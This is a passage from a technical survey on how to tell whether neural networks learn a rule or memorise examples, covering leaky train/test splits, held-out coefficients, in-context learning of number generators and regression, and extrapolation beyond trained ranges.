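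An earlier experiment fits the same explanation. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, Salah and Yevick (2024) kept each pair in only one order, so the dataset contained no mirrors. With modulus 53, test accuracy peaked at 85% when the network trained on half of the remaining pairs, but the network generalised when it trained on 80%. They also raised the modulus to 75, which restored the original number of examples, while still training on half of the pairs. Accuracy improved but did not reach 100%.

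A mirror-free test should therefore use a larger training fraction than a random one. Or the experimenter can keep the random split and report accuracy separately for test pairs with and without a mirror in training. *Refnd* (2026) reports a similar comparison for biological sequences. In one random split, the correlation between a network's predictions and the true values was 0.73 for test sequences at least 80% identical to a training sequence, and 0.50 for those at most 50% identical to any training sequence.

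### Duplicates, rescaled copies and other names for the same problem

Generated datasets often contain exact duplicates. Suppose a program draws 10,000 training problems at random from the 9,409 cells of the modulo 97 table, allowing repeats, and then draws test problems the same way. The training set will contain about 65% of the cells, so a lookup table would score about 65% on the test. Two four-digit numbers can form 81 million pairs, so 10,000 training examples would include almost none of the test problems.

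Rescaled copies are harder to spot. Doubling every entry of a matrix doubles its eigenvalues, so a network that has memorised the eigenvalues of one matrix could double them to answer for the rescaled copy, without being able to compute eigenvalues. Swapping a matrix's rows and columns leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. The experimenter can prevent both leaks by keeping all versions of a matrix on the same side of the split between training and test data. Recurrences and orbits need similar care, because two overlapping stretches of one sequence can share most of their numbers, and if a sequence has a short period, the input can even contain the answer.

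Such a relation is a leak if a network can use it to get test answers without learning most of the rule. In modular addition, swapping the two numbers is a leak because it links only two pairs. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 also leaves the answer unchanged, but repeating this step links all 97 pairs with the same sum, so a network that used this relation everywhere would in effect have learned the rule.

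The same sum can also appear in several encodings. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) enlarged a training set for addition modulo 31 with equivalent encodings, which added examples but no new arithmetic. The delay before generalisation stayed within 10 to 16% of the value predicted for modulus 31, while a prediction based on the number of examples was wrong by a factor of two to four. Counting examples can therefore overstate how much arithmetic a training set contains. A random split of such a set can also put the same sum in both the training and test data. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* avoided this by splitting the number pairs before writing them out as text in different formats.

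A leak can also lower the score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a case outside arithmetic where the examples came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. A random split left many test examples with their partners in the training set, and a classifier's accuracy fell to 24%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split gave 56%. Subtraction modulo 97 could produce the same effect, since 5 − 3 = 2 but 3 − 5 = 95, and a network that copied the answer from the reversed subtraction would be wrong.

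*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) recommends splitting the data by the unit that generates the examples, then checking that no unit appears on both sides. This method covers all these cases.

### Holding out rows, columns, sums or differences

A structured split removes a whole region of the table, so the network cannot rely on nearby cells within that region. A network may fail this seemingly stricter test for reasons unrelated to the rule.

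Many networks represent each number as a separate symbol with its own list of weights, called an embedding, which starts at random values. If no training problem contains 50, training gives its embedding no information about what 50 means, so the network cannot compute 50 + 12 even if it has learned addition perfectly for all the other numbers. If the network uses separate input weights for the first and second numbers, holding out only the problems that start with 50 has the same effect. Numbers written in digits are different, because the training problems still contain 5 and 0 in other numbers.

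Holding out all pairs with a particular answer may train the network never to give that answer. If 13 is never the correct answer during training, every training example trains the network to give 13 a lower probability.

| Held out | What training still contains | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Row a = 50 | 50 as the second number | Uninformative if the two positions have separate weights |
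| Row and column 50 | 50 only as an answer | Uninformative if each number is its own symbol |
| All pairs with sum 13 | 13 as an input, never as an answer | Uninformative, since training discourages the answer 13 |
| Some of the differences b − a | Every number and every answer | Informative, if there are enough examples |

For one of their proofs, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan split the pairs by difference. The training set contains the pairs for which b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, so every number and every answer appears equally often. For p = 7, the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4. The mirror of a pair with difference 1 has difference 6, which is not a square, so every held-out pair except the doubles has its mirror in training. For p = 5, the nonzero squares are 1 and 4, so a pair and its mirror are either both in training or both held out.

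In general, the split separates mirrors when p leaves remainder 3 after division by 4, and keeps them together when p leaves remainder 1. A lookup table that ignores order would therefore score about 1% for p = 101 but 98% for p = 103, where this split leaks almost every answer despite being balanced and carefully designed.

Longer problems allow other structured splits. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) uses a task that involves following a sequence of operations whose order matters, and keeps certain pairs of successive operations out of training. It also confirms that no test sequence or template appears in the training set. However, disturbing the order of the held-out pair changed the final answer in only about 34% of the cases constructed. In the other cases, a network could handle the pair incorrectly and still give the right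 answer.

### When to give the verdict

The time to generalise can vary widely even between runs of the same design. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports five runs that differed only by seed. Four reached 99% test accuracy, after 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000 steps, and the fifth had not reached it after 400,000. At 100,000 steps, two would have looked like memorisers. It is safer to report that a network "did not generalise within 100,000 steps" than that it memorised.

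Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, showed how a delay in generalising can look like a permanent failure. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the overall size of the weights. They found the norm at which a network normally generalised in modular addition, then trained networks with the norm held at a fixed multiple, ρ, of that value. For multiples between 0.85 and 1.15, the time to generalise was proportional to e^(7.5ρ), so raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubled it. Networks held at a high norm seemed unable to generalise only because training ended too soon. This relation depends on the network's design and changes with layer normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal values.

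Power and colleagues' division run generalised after about a million steps without weight decay. This is a reason for caution about Kataria's conjecture that weight decay below about 1.0 prevents generalisation however long training lasts, since his runs stopped at 150,000 steps.

The delay itself also doesn't show what the network finally learned. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same 70% of the modulo 113 table and changed only the scale of the starting weights. Only the networks with large starting weights had a long delay, but both groups ended up with the same kind of internal features.

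A flat training loss is not a safe reason to stop either. The loss, which training minimises, depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct answers as well as on whether it gets them right. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan followed 20 runs for modulus 31 over a period fixed in advance, from step 4,500 to step 12,000. Training accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92 and 98%. Their training method moved the weights a fixed distance at every step, however small the gradient. Under more usual training, the loss may keep falling by amounts too small to see on an ordinary plot. In the random-split run of Tian and colleagues, it fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 after training accuracy had reached 100%.

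Sometimes the network's internal features show progress before its answers do. In the same 20 runs, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to the features, using only the training pairs. It got 90% of the held-out pairs right by step 6,500, more than 3,000 steps before the network did. But in their transformers the refitted layer lagged behind the network, and Manning-Coe and colleagues found no sign of progress before generalisation in networks trained to classify the states of a magnet. The lack of an early signal is therefore weak evidence that a network will never generalise.

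A network with partial accuracy may still improve with more training. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), test accuracy on modular multiplication stayed just above 50% before jumping to nearly 100%. A network can also lose what it has learned. Larger transformers trained by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan reached 99% held-out accuracy, then began making errors on training pairs within 1,400 to 5,700 steps, and six of the ten runs ended below 99%.

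A stopping rule should therefore require held-out accuracy to stay high. Bi and colleagues counted a run as generalising only if its held-out accuracy averaged more than 98% over 40 successive measurements, with a standard deviation below two percentage points, and its training accuracy exceeded 99.5%.

### What a clean pass leaves open

A high, stable score on a mirror-free split rules out lookup memorisation as the main explanation, whether or not the lookup depends on the order of the numbers. The network could still have learned a substitute rule that fails on a small group of cases. For example, the rule from the modulo 5 example, which counts repeated numbers only once, is wrong for every double except 0 + 0. Doubles make up about 1% of the modulo 97 table, so a network following that rule would still score about 99% on a random test set. The network could also be interpolating if it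 receives the numbers in a form that gives nearby problems related answers.

The score is also weak evidence about other rules in the same family. For example, if the task is to compute ax + c modulo 97, where a, c and x can each take 97 values, there are 912,673 possible problems. A random 10% used for training would include about ten values of x for each of the 9,409 functions defined by a choice of a and c. The held-out problems would then test new operands and combinations, but hardly ever a function that was absent from training.

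## Holding out coefficient values inside the trained range

To test whether a network can use a function it wasn't trained on, the experimenter must remove every example of that function from the training data, whatever the operand. There are four common designs, shown here for ax + c modulo 97. In each, the held-out values fall within the trained range. Coefficients larger than any in training test extrapolation instead.

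| Held out | What the network must do | What could pass without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A single value, a = 50 | Use a multiplier it has never met | Averaging the answers for a = 49 and a = 51, if answers vary smoothly |
| A gap, a = 40 to 60 | The same, without close neighbours | Averaging across the gap, if answers change in a straight line |
| A combination, a = 50 with c = 7 | Put together two values it knows separately | Taking the answer for a = 50, c = 8 and subtracting 1 |
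| A modulus, 97 itself | Wrap around at a new point | A method that works only for some moduli |

In ordinary arithmetic, 5x lies exactly halfway between 4x and 6x, so averaging passes the first test, and it passes the second however wide the gap. A gap helps only if the answer curves as the coefficient changes, because the interpolation error then grows with the square of the gap's width. Simple averaging also fails when the answer is a remainder. For x = 20, 4x and 6x modulo 97 are 80 and 23, which average 51.5, but 5x modulo 97 is 3.

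If the input format gives each value of a its own symbol, a failure on a held-out value such as a = 50 is as uninformative as a failure on a missing row of the addition table. Many experiments avoid this by hiding the coefficients and giving the network several solved examples of one function. The network then has to answer a new example without any change to its weights, which is known as in-context learning. Researchers usually call each choice of coefficients a task.

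### Unseen combinations of seen values

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, used z = ax + by modulo 29, which has 29 × 29 = 841 tasks. Their transformers saw up to 32 solved examples from one task. The researchers chose the training tasks in fours, as the corners of rectangles in the table of a and b. They also held out some operand pairs (x, y), which allowed them to distinguish four outcomes:

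| Trained task, trained operands | Trained task, new operands | New task, trained operands | New task, new operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

All four occurred in six-layer networks. The networks in the third row could work out new coefficients but could apply them only to operand pairs from training, so an experimenter should hold out operands and coefficients together.

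Networks trained on 256 or more tasks could solve new ones. With exactly 256, the six-layer network's accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell as training continued. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) repeated the design with 32 to 512 training tasks. With 256 or 512, their networks did well on new tasks with trained operands, whatever share of the operand pairs they had trained on. They did well on new tasks with new operands only at the highest task counts, and one of the two training methods also required a large share of the operand pairs.

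This design also leaks information about held-out tasks into training. For example, the pair (6, 10) is twice (3, 5), so its answers are twice those of 3x + 5y modulo 29. Each pair other than (0, 0) has 27 other nonzero multiples. If 256 of the 841 tasks are chosen at random for training, and such a pair is held out, there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that none of its multiples is in training. A stricter test would hold out each pair together with all these multiples.

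### Predicting a number generator

A linear congruential generator is a simple formula that computers use to produce numbers that look random:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + c mod m

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to continue such sequences without showing them a or c. With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a start of 1, the next number is 5 + 3 = 8. Then 5 × 8 + 3 = 43 leaves a remainder of 11, and so on:

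| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| In binary | 0001 | 1000 | 1011 | 1010 | 0101 | 1100 | 1111 | 1110 | 1001 |

The sequence continues 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and returns to 1 after visiting all 16 numbers. A sequence has this full period when c shares no factor with m, a − 1 is divisible by every prime factor of m, and a − 1 is also divisible by 4 if m is. Here c = 3, m = 16 and a − 1 = 4, so all three conditions hold.

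The first test used the same modulus in training and testing. Tao and colleagues reserved 64 values of a and 64 of c for testing and trained the models on 100,000 sequences with other coefficients. The training sequences had a mixture of periods, while every test sequence had the full period. An attention head is the part of a transformer that selects which earlier numbers to use. For m = 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head was enough for this test.

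The second test also held out the modulus. The training moduli ranged up to 1.2 times the largest test modulus but left out the test moduli. This task required at least three layers, and accuracy fell sharply with fewer. Tao and colleagues describe the coefficients excluded from training in two ways, as the reserved values and as the 64 × 64 pairs. Removing only the pairs would make this a test of unseen combinations rather than unseen values.

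With larger networks and numbers split into bytes, the method worked for a fixed modulus as large as m = 2^32, about 4.3 billion. Given enough of the sequence, the best network predicted 100% of the next numbers correctly on unseen coefficients, but only one of five runs at that size reached 100% and stayed there. For unseen moduli, the method worked up to 2^16, or 65,536, and only 60% accuracy was needed to count as success.

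### The method inside the network

The last binary digit in the table alternates between 1 and 0. The last two digits repeat every four steps and the last three every eight. The reason is that 2^k divides m when m is a larger power of two, so the lowest k bits follow a small generator of their own:

x(t+1) mod 2^k = (a·(x(t) mod 2^k) + c) mod 2^k

The higher bits don't affect the lower ones. To predict the number after 14, one can therefore look eight steps back, find 0001, and copy its last three bits. Predicting the top bit also requires noticing that this sequence always rises by 4 modulo 16 over four steps, as from 1 to 5 and from 8 to 12. Adding 4 to the 5 at step 4 gives the correct answer, 9.

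Tao and colleagues found much the same method in the fixed-modulus network. Its accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each time another bit became available for copying. To predict a number, the network attended most strongly to the number 2^k steps earlier, using the largest k that the length of the sequence so far allowed. When they removed every attention link except this strongest one, the network could still copy the low bits but no longer got the high bits right.

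For unseen moduli, one attention head used the largest number so far as an estimate of m. In a sequence with m = 2,048, the estimate was about 2,033. Tao and colleagues hypothesise that the network then corrects this estimate using the low bits. If the lowest five bits repeat as expected, m is probably a multiple of 32, and the multiple nearest to 2,033 is 2,048.

A person who knows m needs far fewer numbers. In the example, the first two differences are 7 and 3, so 7a = 3 modulo 16, which gives a = 5 and then c = 8 − 5 = 3. For any full-period generator whose modulus is a power of two, the first difference is odd, so the equation has exactly one solution and three numbers are enough to predict the rest. The networks needed far more, and the number they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of m. They had learned a method that works for unseen a and c, but the evidence does not suggest that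 they solve for them.

### How a pass can mislead

Many generators have short periods. With m = 16, a = 7 and c = 3, the sequence is 1, 10, 9, 2, 1, 10, so a network can continue it by copying earlier terms. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the networks first learned the sequences that repeated within the visible context. Accuracy on longer periods rose later, at the same time as test accuracy in the unseen-modulus task. Networks trained only on short periods did not generalise, while those trained only on long periods generalised without a delay. On a test that included short periods, copied answers would have been counted as evidence that a network knew the rule.

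Restricting the test to full periods still leaves a shortcut. When m is a power of two, the second half of the cycle is the first half with the top bit flipped, so 1, 8, 11, 10 becomes 9, 0, 3, 2. If the context covers more than half the period, a model can answer perfectly by copying the number from half a period earlier and flipping its top bit. The context should therefore be much shorter than half the period. Tao and colleagues, for example, used 256 numbers with an unseen modulus of 2,048.

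A model can also get partial credit by copying the low bits. For m = 2,048, each number has 11 bits. After 128 numbers, the model can copy the lowest seven bits and guess the other four, which gives the exact number 1 time in 16 (6.25%), compared with 0.05% for a blind guess. If the experimenter scored individual bits, the same strategy would get about 82%. A suitable baseline for these sequences therefore copies the repeating low bits and guesses the rest.

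Holding out values of a and c does not test the three lowest bits on unseen coefficients, because those bits depend on a and c only modulo 8. A full period requires a to be 1 or 5 modulo 8 and c to be odd, which leaves eight possible combinations, and a large training set contains all of them. Only the higher bits test unseen coefficients, so accuracy should be reported for each bit separately.

The unseen moduli were also close to trained ones. In the largest experiment, Tao and colleagues trained on 32,768 moduli between 1,024 and 65,536, about half of the whole numbers in that range. The full-period condition narrows the test further, because if m is prime, the only multiplier that meets it is a = 1, which turns the generator into repeated addition. The test moduli were therefore numbers with repeated small factors, such as 2,048 or 2,352 = 2⁴ × 3 × 7², which suit a digit-based method.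 The base used to write the numbers also made a difference, with base 256 favouring powers of 2 and base 243 favouring powers of 3. Success on these moduli is weak evidence about a prime modulus such as 2,039.

### Generators that hide their state

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, then studied permuted congruential generators, the family that includes the default generator of the numerical library NumPy. These generators update a hidden number with the same recurrence, but shift, mix and rotate its bits and output only some of them. This spreads the slowly repeating high bits over the whole output and removes the easily predicted low bits.

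The transformers still predicted sequences with unseen a and c, for moduli from 2^14 to 2^22. To exceed 90% accuracy, they needed about ½√m earlier numbers as context, or 1,024 when m = 2^22. On a simpler variant of the generator that outputs only the top bit, with m = 2^16, accuracy at the 256th position was 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. For moduli of 2^20 and above, training failed within the available number of steps unless the network started from weights learned on a smaller modulus and its early training included some sequences with smaller moduli.

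For m = 2^16, more than 500 million pairs of a and c give a full-period sequence, and training on about a million of them, or 0.2%, was enough for the network to generalise to held-out pairs. As Tao and Barkeshli added training pairs, training accuracy at the 64th position fell while test accuracy at the 128th rose. They interpret this as a shift from memorisation to a more general strategy. A network that has memorised a short list of possible coefficients can identify the right pair from a few numbers, but a general method needs more of the sequence.

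### Two ideal predictors

For some tasks, an experimenter can calculate exactly what a network would answer if it had learned the rule and what it would answer if it had memorised its examples. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) did this for linear regression. Each task was a vector w of eight coefficients. The answer to an input x was w·x, the sum of each coefficient times the matching entry of x, plus random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer saw up to 16 examples per sequence, and the tasks in its training sequences all came from a fixed list of M vectors.

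The best possible predictor for the training data averages over this list, giving more weight to the vectors that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²)

Here Sᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that vector wᵢ makes on the examples so far, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. The best predictor for new vectors, drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution as the list, is ridge regression:

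ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X is an example input, y contains the corresponding answers, and I is the identity matrix. With a single coefficient, the formula reduces to Σxy/(Σx² + σ²).

Suppose the list holds two coefficients, 1 and 3, and the examples have x = 1 and x = 2 with noiseless answers. If the true coefficient is 2.4, the answers are 2.4 and 4.8. The squared errors add up to 9.8 for the coefficient 1 and 1.8 for the coefficient 3, so the weight on 3 is about nine million times the weight on 1. The weighted average of the list is 3.00, while ridge regression gives 12/5.25 = 2.29.

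| True coefficient | List average | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (trained) | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| 2.4 (new) | 3.00 | 2.29 |
| 2 (new, halfway) | 2.00 | 1.90 |

The list average is better on the trained value because it has fewer possible values to distinguish. It is also better on the new value in the last row, but only because 2 is exactly halfway between the two entries, so an experimenter who tests only midpoints could mistake a network that memorises for one that generalises.

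Raventós and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of the list average and ridge regression. The network behaved like the list average with up to about 64 training tasks. As the number of tasks increased further, it began to do better than the list average on new tasks and gradually approached ridge regression. They placed the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, because additional training moved the network towards the list average below that point and towards ridge regression above it. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and raising the number of coefficients from 8 to 32 increased it about fourfold.

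Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the comparison into a score. If h is the network, M the memorising predictor, G the generalising one and d a distance between predictions, then

score = ½ + [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / 2d(G, M)

The score is 0 for a network that matches G and 1 for one that matches M. In the example with a true value of 2.4, a network that estimates the coefficient as 2.5 scores 0.3. But an estimate of 10 would score 1 even though it is far from both G and M, so researchers should also report the absolute distances.

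The same approach works for an exact rule. Suppose the training set covers 10% of the 9,409 functions of the form ax + c modulo 97. After one solved example, 97 functions still fit, and each gives a different answer at any other x, so a general solver would be right 1% of the time. On a trained function, a memoriser would have only about ten candidates, so it would be right about 10% of the time. After two examples at different values of x, both would be right on trained functions, but only the general solver would be right on new ones. Accuracy above 1% on trained functions after one example is therefore a second sign of memorisation, besides failure on new functions.

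### How many coefficients, and which ones

Whether a network generalises depends on how widely the training tasks are spread, as well as how many there are. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this on linear regression with ten coefficients. The coefficient vectors all had length 1, so they lay on a sphere, and the training vectors came from a cap around one pole. When the cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, the networks did well only inside it. With larger caps, they did well everywhere on the sphere, including near the opposite pole. Adding noise to the answers raised this threshold to about 135°.

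The gap is smaller than it appears from these angles. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. The result is still stronger than interpolation, because no weighted average of vectors in the 120° cap comes close to the opposite pole.

Turnbull and Simon (2026) raise a more basic problem with the ridge comparison in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. Kernel regression, the similarity method that scored below chance on modular addition, can come close to passing it. As the training set grows, kernel regression first learns simple parts of the memorising solution, which happen to approximate ridge regression, and only later learns the details that tie it to the training list. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the generalising solution is an underfitted version of the memorising one.

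The approximation multiplies each example's input by its answer, adds up the results and rescales the total, without the matrix inverse in the ridge formula. With L examples and d coefficients, it captures L/(L + d + 1) of the ridge solution, or 64% for 16 examples and eight coefficients. It is therefore a substitute rule in the sense used here. Predictions that are systematically too small in magnitude would distinguish it from ridge regression, but a drop in error on new tasks would not.

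Turnbull and Simon also show that a few well-chosen tasks can be enough for a network to generalise. A network with fixed internal features generalised from four tasks with three coefficients each, spread evenly in all directions, and had not begun to memorise after a billion training samples. They then trained transformers on sets of 256 tasks that had the same average and spread but different shapes. The set with ordinary random variation led to memorisation soonest, but when they adjusted the set to match a bell-shaped distribution more closely, the network generalised throughout training. This evidence comes only from linear regression, but it is enough reason to report how the training coefficients were distributed as well as how many there were.

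### Four predictors for Markov chains

Comparing the network with two ideal predictors is not enough if it could be following a simpler rule that treats trained and new tasks alike. For example, a network predicting a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, could count single states or pairs of states. After the sequence A B A B A, counting single states would predict another A, the most common state so far, while counting pairs would predict B, which has followed A every time.

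*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), a study of transformers trained on a finite set of such chains, identified four strategies. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, calculated an ideal predictor for each, using chains with ten states:

| | Uses single states | Uses pairs of states |
|---|---|---|
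| Memorising | Identifies the training chain from how often each state occurs | Identifies the training chain from the transitions |
| Generalising | Predicts from how often each state has occurred | Predicts from what has followed the current state |

Early in training, the two-layer transformer used the generalising strategy based on single states. It did about equally well on trained and new chains, so comparing its performance on the two would show no sign of memorisation. But this strategy ignores the current state, which the correct answer depends on. Only comparing the transformer with all four predictors shows that it was using a substitute rule.

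The network's next strategy depended on the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94, it went on to memorise. With more, it switched abruptly to the pair-based generalising strategy, but if there were fewer than about 7,000 chains, it later drifted into memorising. A network trained with roughly 94 to 7,000 chains would therefore pass a test on new chains at one checkpoint and fail it at a later one.

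Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race between the two strategies. When they made the network learn the generalising strategy more slowly, the threshold roughly doubled, and when they helped it memorise by telling it which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. Close to 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random seed, with some runs generalising early and others still not generalising after 50,000 steps. They link the second threshold to the network's limited capacity to store and retrieve chains.

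| Task | Layers | Training tasks at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| ax + by modulo 29 | 6 | 256 |
| Linear regression, eight coefficients | 4 | 2,048–4,096 |
| Linear regression, eight coefficients | 8 | 16,384–32,768 |
| Markov chains, to generalise at some point | 2 | About 94 |
| Markov chains, to keep generalising | 2 | About 7,000 |

The regression thresholds correspond to the last row, since they also mark where further training no longer moves the network towards memorisation. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 7,000 by measuring how long networks trained on fewer chains kept generalising and estimating the number of chains at which that time would become infinite. A second estimate, based on the falling share of chains that the networks memorised, is about 5,000.

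## Testing beyond the trained range of sizes and lengths

A network that can use new coefficients between the trained ones may still fail on larger ones. Predicting outputs for inputs outside the training range is called extrapolation. To test it, the experimenter trains the network on operands or coefficients in one range, say from 1 to 100, and tests it at several distances above or below that range. A plot of error against distance from the boundary is more useful than a single score because its shape can suggest why the network fails. A sudden jump at the boundary suggests that part of the input has no trained weights, while a steady rise suggests that the network has learned an approximation that becomes less accurate with distance.

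The test requires an input format that can represent numbers outside the trained range. In addition modulo 97, if each number is a separate symbol, numbers above 96 have no symbol and can't be tested, but if the network reads digits, the experimenter can ask for 150 + 60 modulo 97, which is 16.

### Larger numbers and more terms

*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) describes a benchmark of school mathematics with separate interpolation and extrapolation sets. The training data had two million questions for each type of problem, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. The interpolation set had new questions of the same sizes as those in training, while the extrapolation set had larger numbers, longer lists or more terms. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right. The best network, a transformer,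 scored 76% on interpolation and 50% on extrapolation.

Only some types of problem had an extrapolation version, so these averages cover different sets of types, and the drop of 26 points does not measure how much worse the networks do outside the trained range. On individual types of problem, the networks did well at adding and subtracting larger numbers than any in training, but failed completely at adding more numbers than in training. Saxton and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to add all the numbers in parallel instead of keeping a running total.

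One error occurred inside the trained range. The networks were trained on sums of up to ten numbers and could add seven large random numbers, but they gave 6 as the sum of seven ones. If the researchers had tested sums of ones only with eleven terms, beyond the trained range, the error would have looked like a failure to extrapolate.

### The Madsen and Johansen criterion

In 2018, Trask and colleagues introduced the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU), a network layer designed for arithmetic. It pushes its weights towards −1, 0 or 1 so that it can add or subtract its inputs exactly. Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, asked how to tell whether such a layer has succeeded. In their task, the network receives 100 numbers and must sum two overlapping groups of 25, then add, subtract, multiply or divide the two sums. By default, the inputs lie between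 1 and 2 in training and between 2 and 6 in the test.

Researchers had compared such networks by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and correct answers, but it is hard to know how low this error must be to indicate a correct solution. Madsen and Johansen therefore calculate the error of a solution that is exact except for errors of ε = 0.00001 in the weights that form the two sums. A network succeeds if its mean squared error on the test range is below this solution's.

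A rough calculation shows why each operation needs its own threshold. The test inputs average 4, so each group sums to about 100 and all the inputs together to about 400. If every weight is too large by 0.00001, each of the two sums is too large by about 0.004:

| Operation | Typical answer | Error of the nearly exact solution | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | 0.008 | 0.000064 |
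| Multiplication | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

A mean squared error of 0.1 would pass for multiplication, but for addition it would be more than 1,500 times the threshold.

An average over seeds can mislead here, as it did for Gray's bimodal runs. If nine runs have almost no error and the tenth has an error of 1,000, the mean is about 100. Madsen and Johansen therefore report success rates. Over 100 seeds, a unit designed for multiplication succeeded in 31% of runs (95% interval 23% to 41%), and the full NALU succeeded in none. An ordinary linear layer always succeeded at addition but succeeded at subtraction in only 7% of runs. Such a layer can represent subtraction as easily as addition, so the failures came from training.

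*Neural Arithmetic Units* (2020) reused the criterion, but *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) still found no agreed measure of extrapolation. The primer also warns against dividing a network's error by that of an untrained network, because untrained networks usually perform so poorly that any trained network looks good by comparison. A pass under the criterion covers only the tested range, since the small weight errors it tolerates produce larger absolute errors on larger inputs.

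### Why a linear rule can pass and a quadratic one fail

Many networks use units called ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of these units with one input computes a line made of straight pieces, and training places the joints where the data curve. There are no examples outside the range of the data to determine where more joints should go, so the last piece usually continues straight.

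Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, illustrate this with x² on inputs from −3 to 3. The slope at x = 3 is 6, so beyond that point the network gives roughly 6x − 9. The error is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², the square of the distance from the boundary:

| x | x² | 6x − 9 | Error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 6% |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 9 | 25% |
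| 10 | 100 | 51 | 49 | 49% |

A ReLU network trained on |x|, which consists of two straight lines meeting at 0, extrapolates with almost no error because its two outermost linear pieces match those lines.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how general this behaviour is. They trained ReLU networks in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, and fitted straight lines to the predictions along thousands of directions outside the training range. The coefficient of determination (R²), which is 1 for a perfect fit, was always above 0.99. The networks extrapolated linear rules well across many settings, but not quadratic, cosine or square-root rules. Xu and colleagues also proved that the predictions of an idealised, infinitely wide two-layer network approach a straight line in every direction from the origin.

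"How Neural Networks Extrapolate" shows that a network needs suitable training data to extrapolate even a linear rule. An idealised network learns the rule everywhere if the training data cover all directions from the origin. In experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when one input had been constant in training or some inputs had taken only negative values.

Correct answers for 3x + 5 outside the trained range are weak evidence that the network learned the rule, because joining the training points with straight lines and extending the last one would give the same answers. Wrong answers for x² outside the range are also weak evidence that the network memorised its examples, because it may have learned an approximation that is good only inside the range. The rule ax + c is linear only while a is fixed. If a and x are both inputs, doubling both makes ax four times as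 large, so extending a straight line gives wrong answers.

Networks with other units fail differently. In the x² experiment of Rocha and colleagues, a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are common in transformers, gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed x² more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks, so a test just outside the trained range would have overstated its ability to extrapolate. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network of squaring units extrapolated quadratic rules well but a four-layer one did not. Extrapolation depends partly on how well the network's design happens to suit the rule.

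Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of unbounded error to networks that output unrestricted numbers and do not normalise their internal values. They cite other experiments, on networks with many inputs, in which predictions drifted towards a constant. The constant can look plausible, so this failure is easier to miss than unbounded error.

### Longer numbers bring new difficulties

When a network reads numbers as digits, larger numbers make the text longer. The extra length can lower the score even if the network handles each digit as well as before. If it gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets 90% of ten-digit answers completely right but only 37% of 100-digit answers. Longer sums also contain more carries and longer chains of carries.

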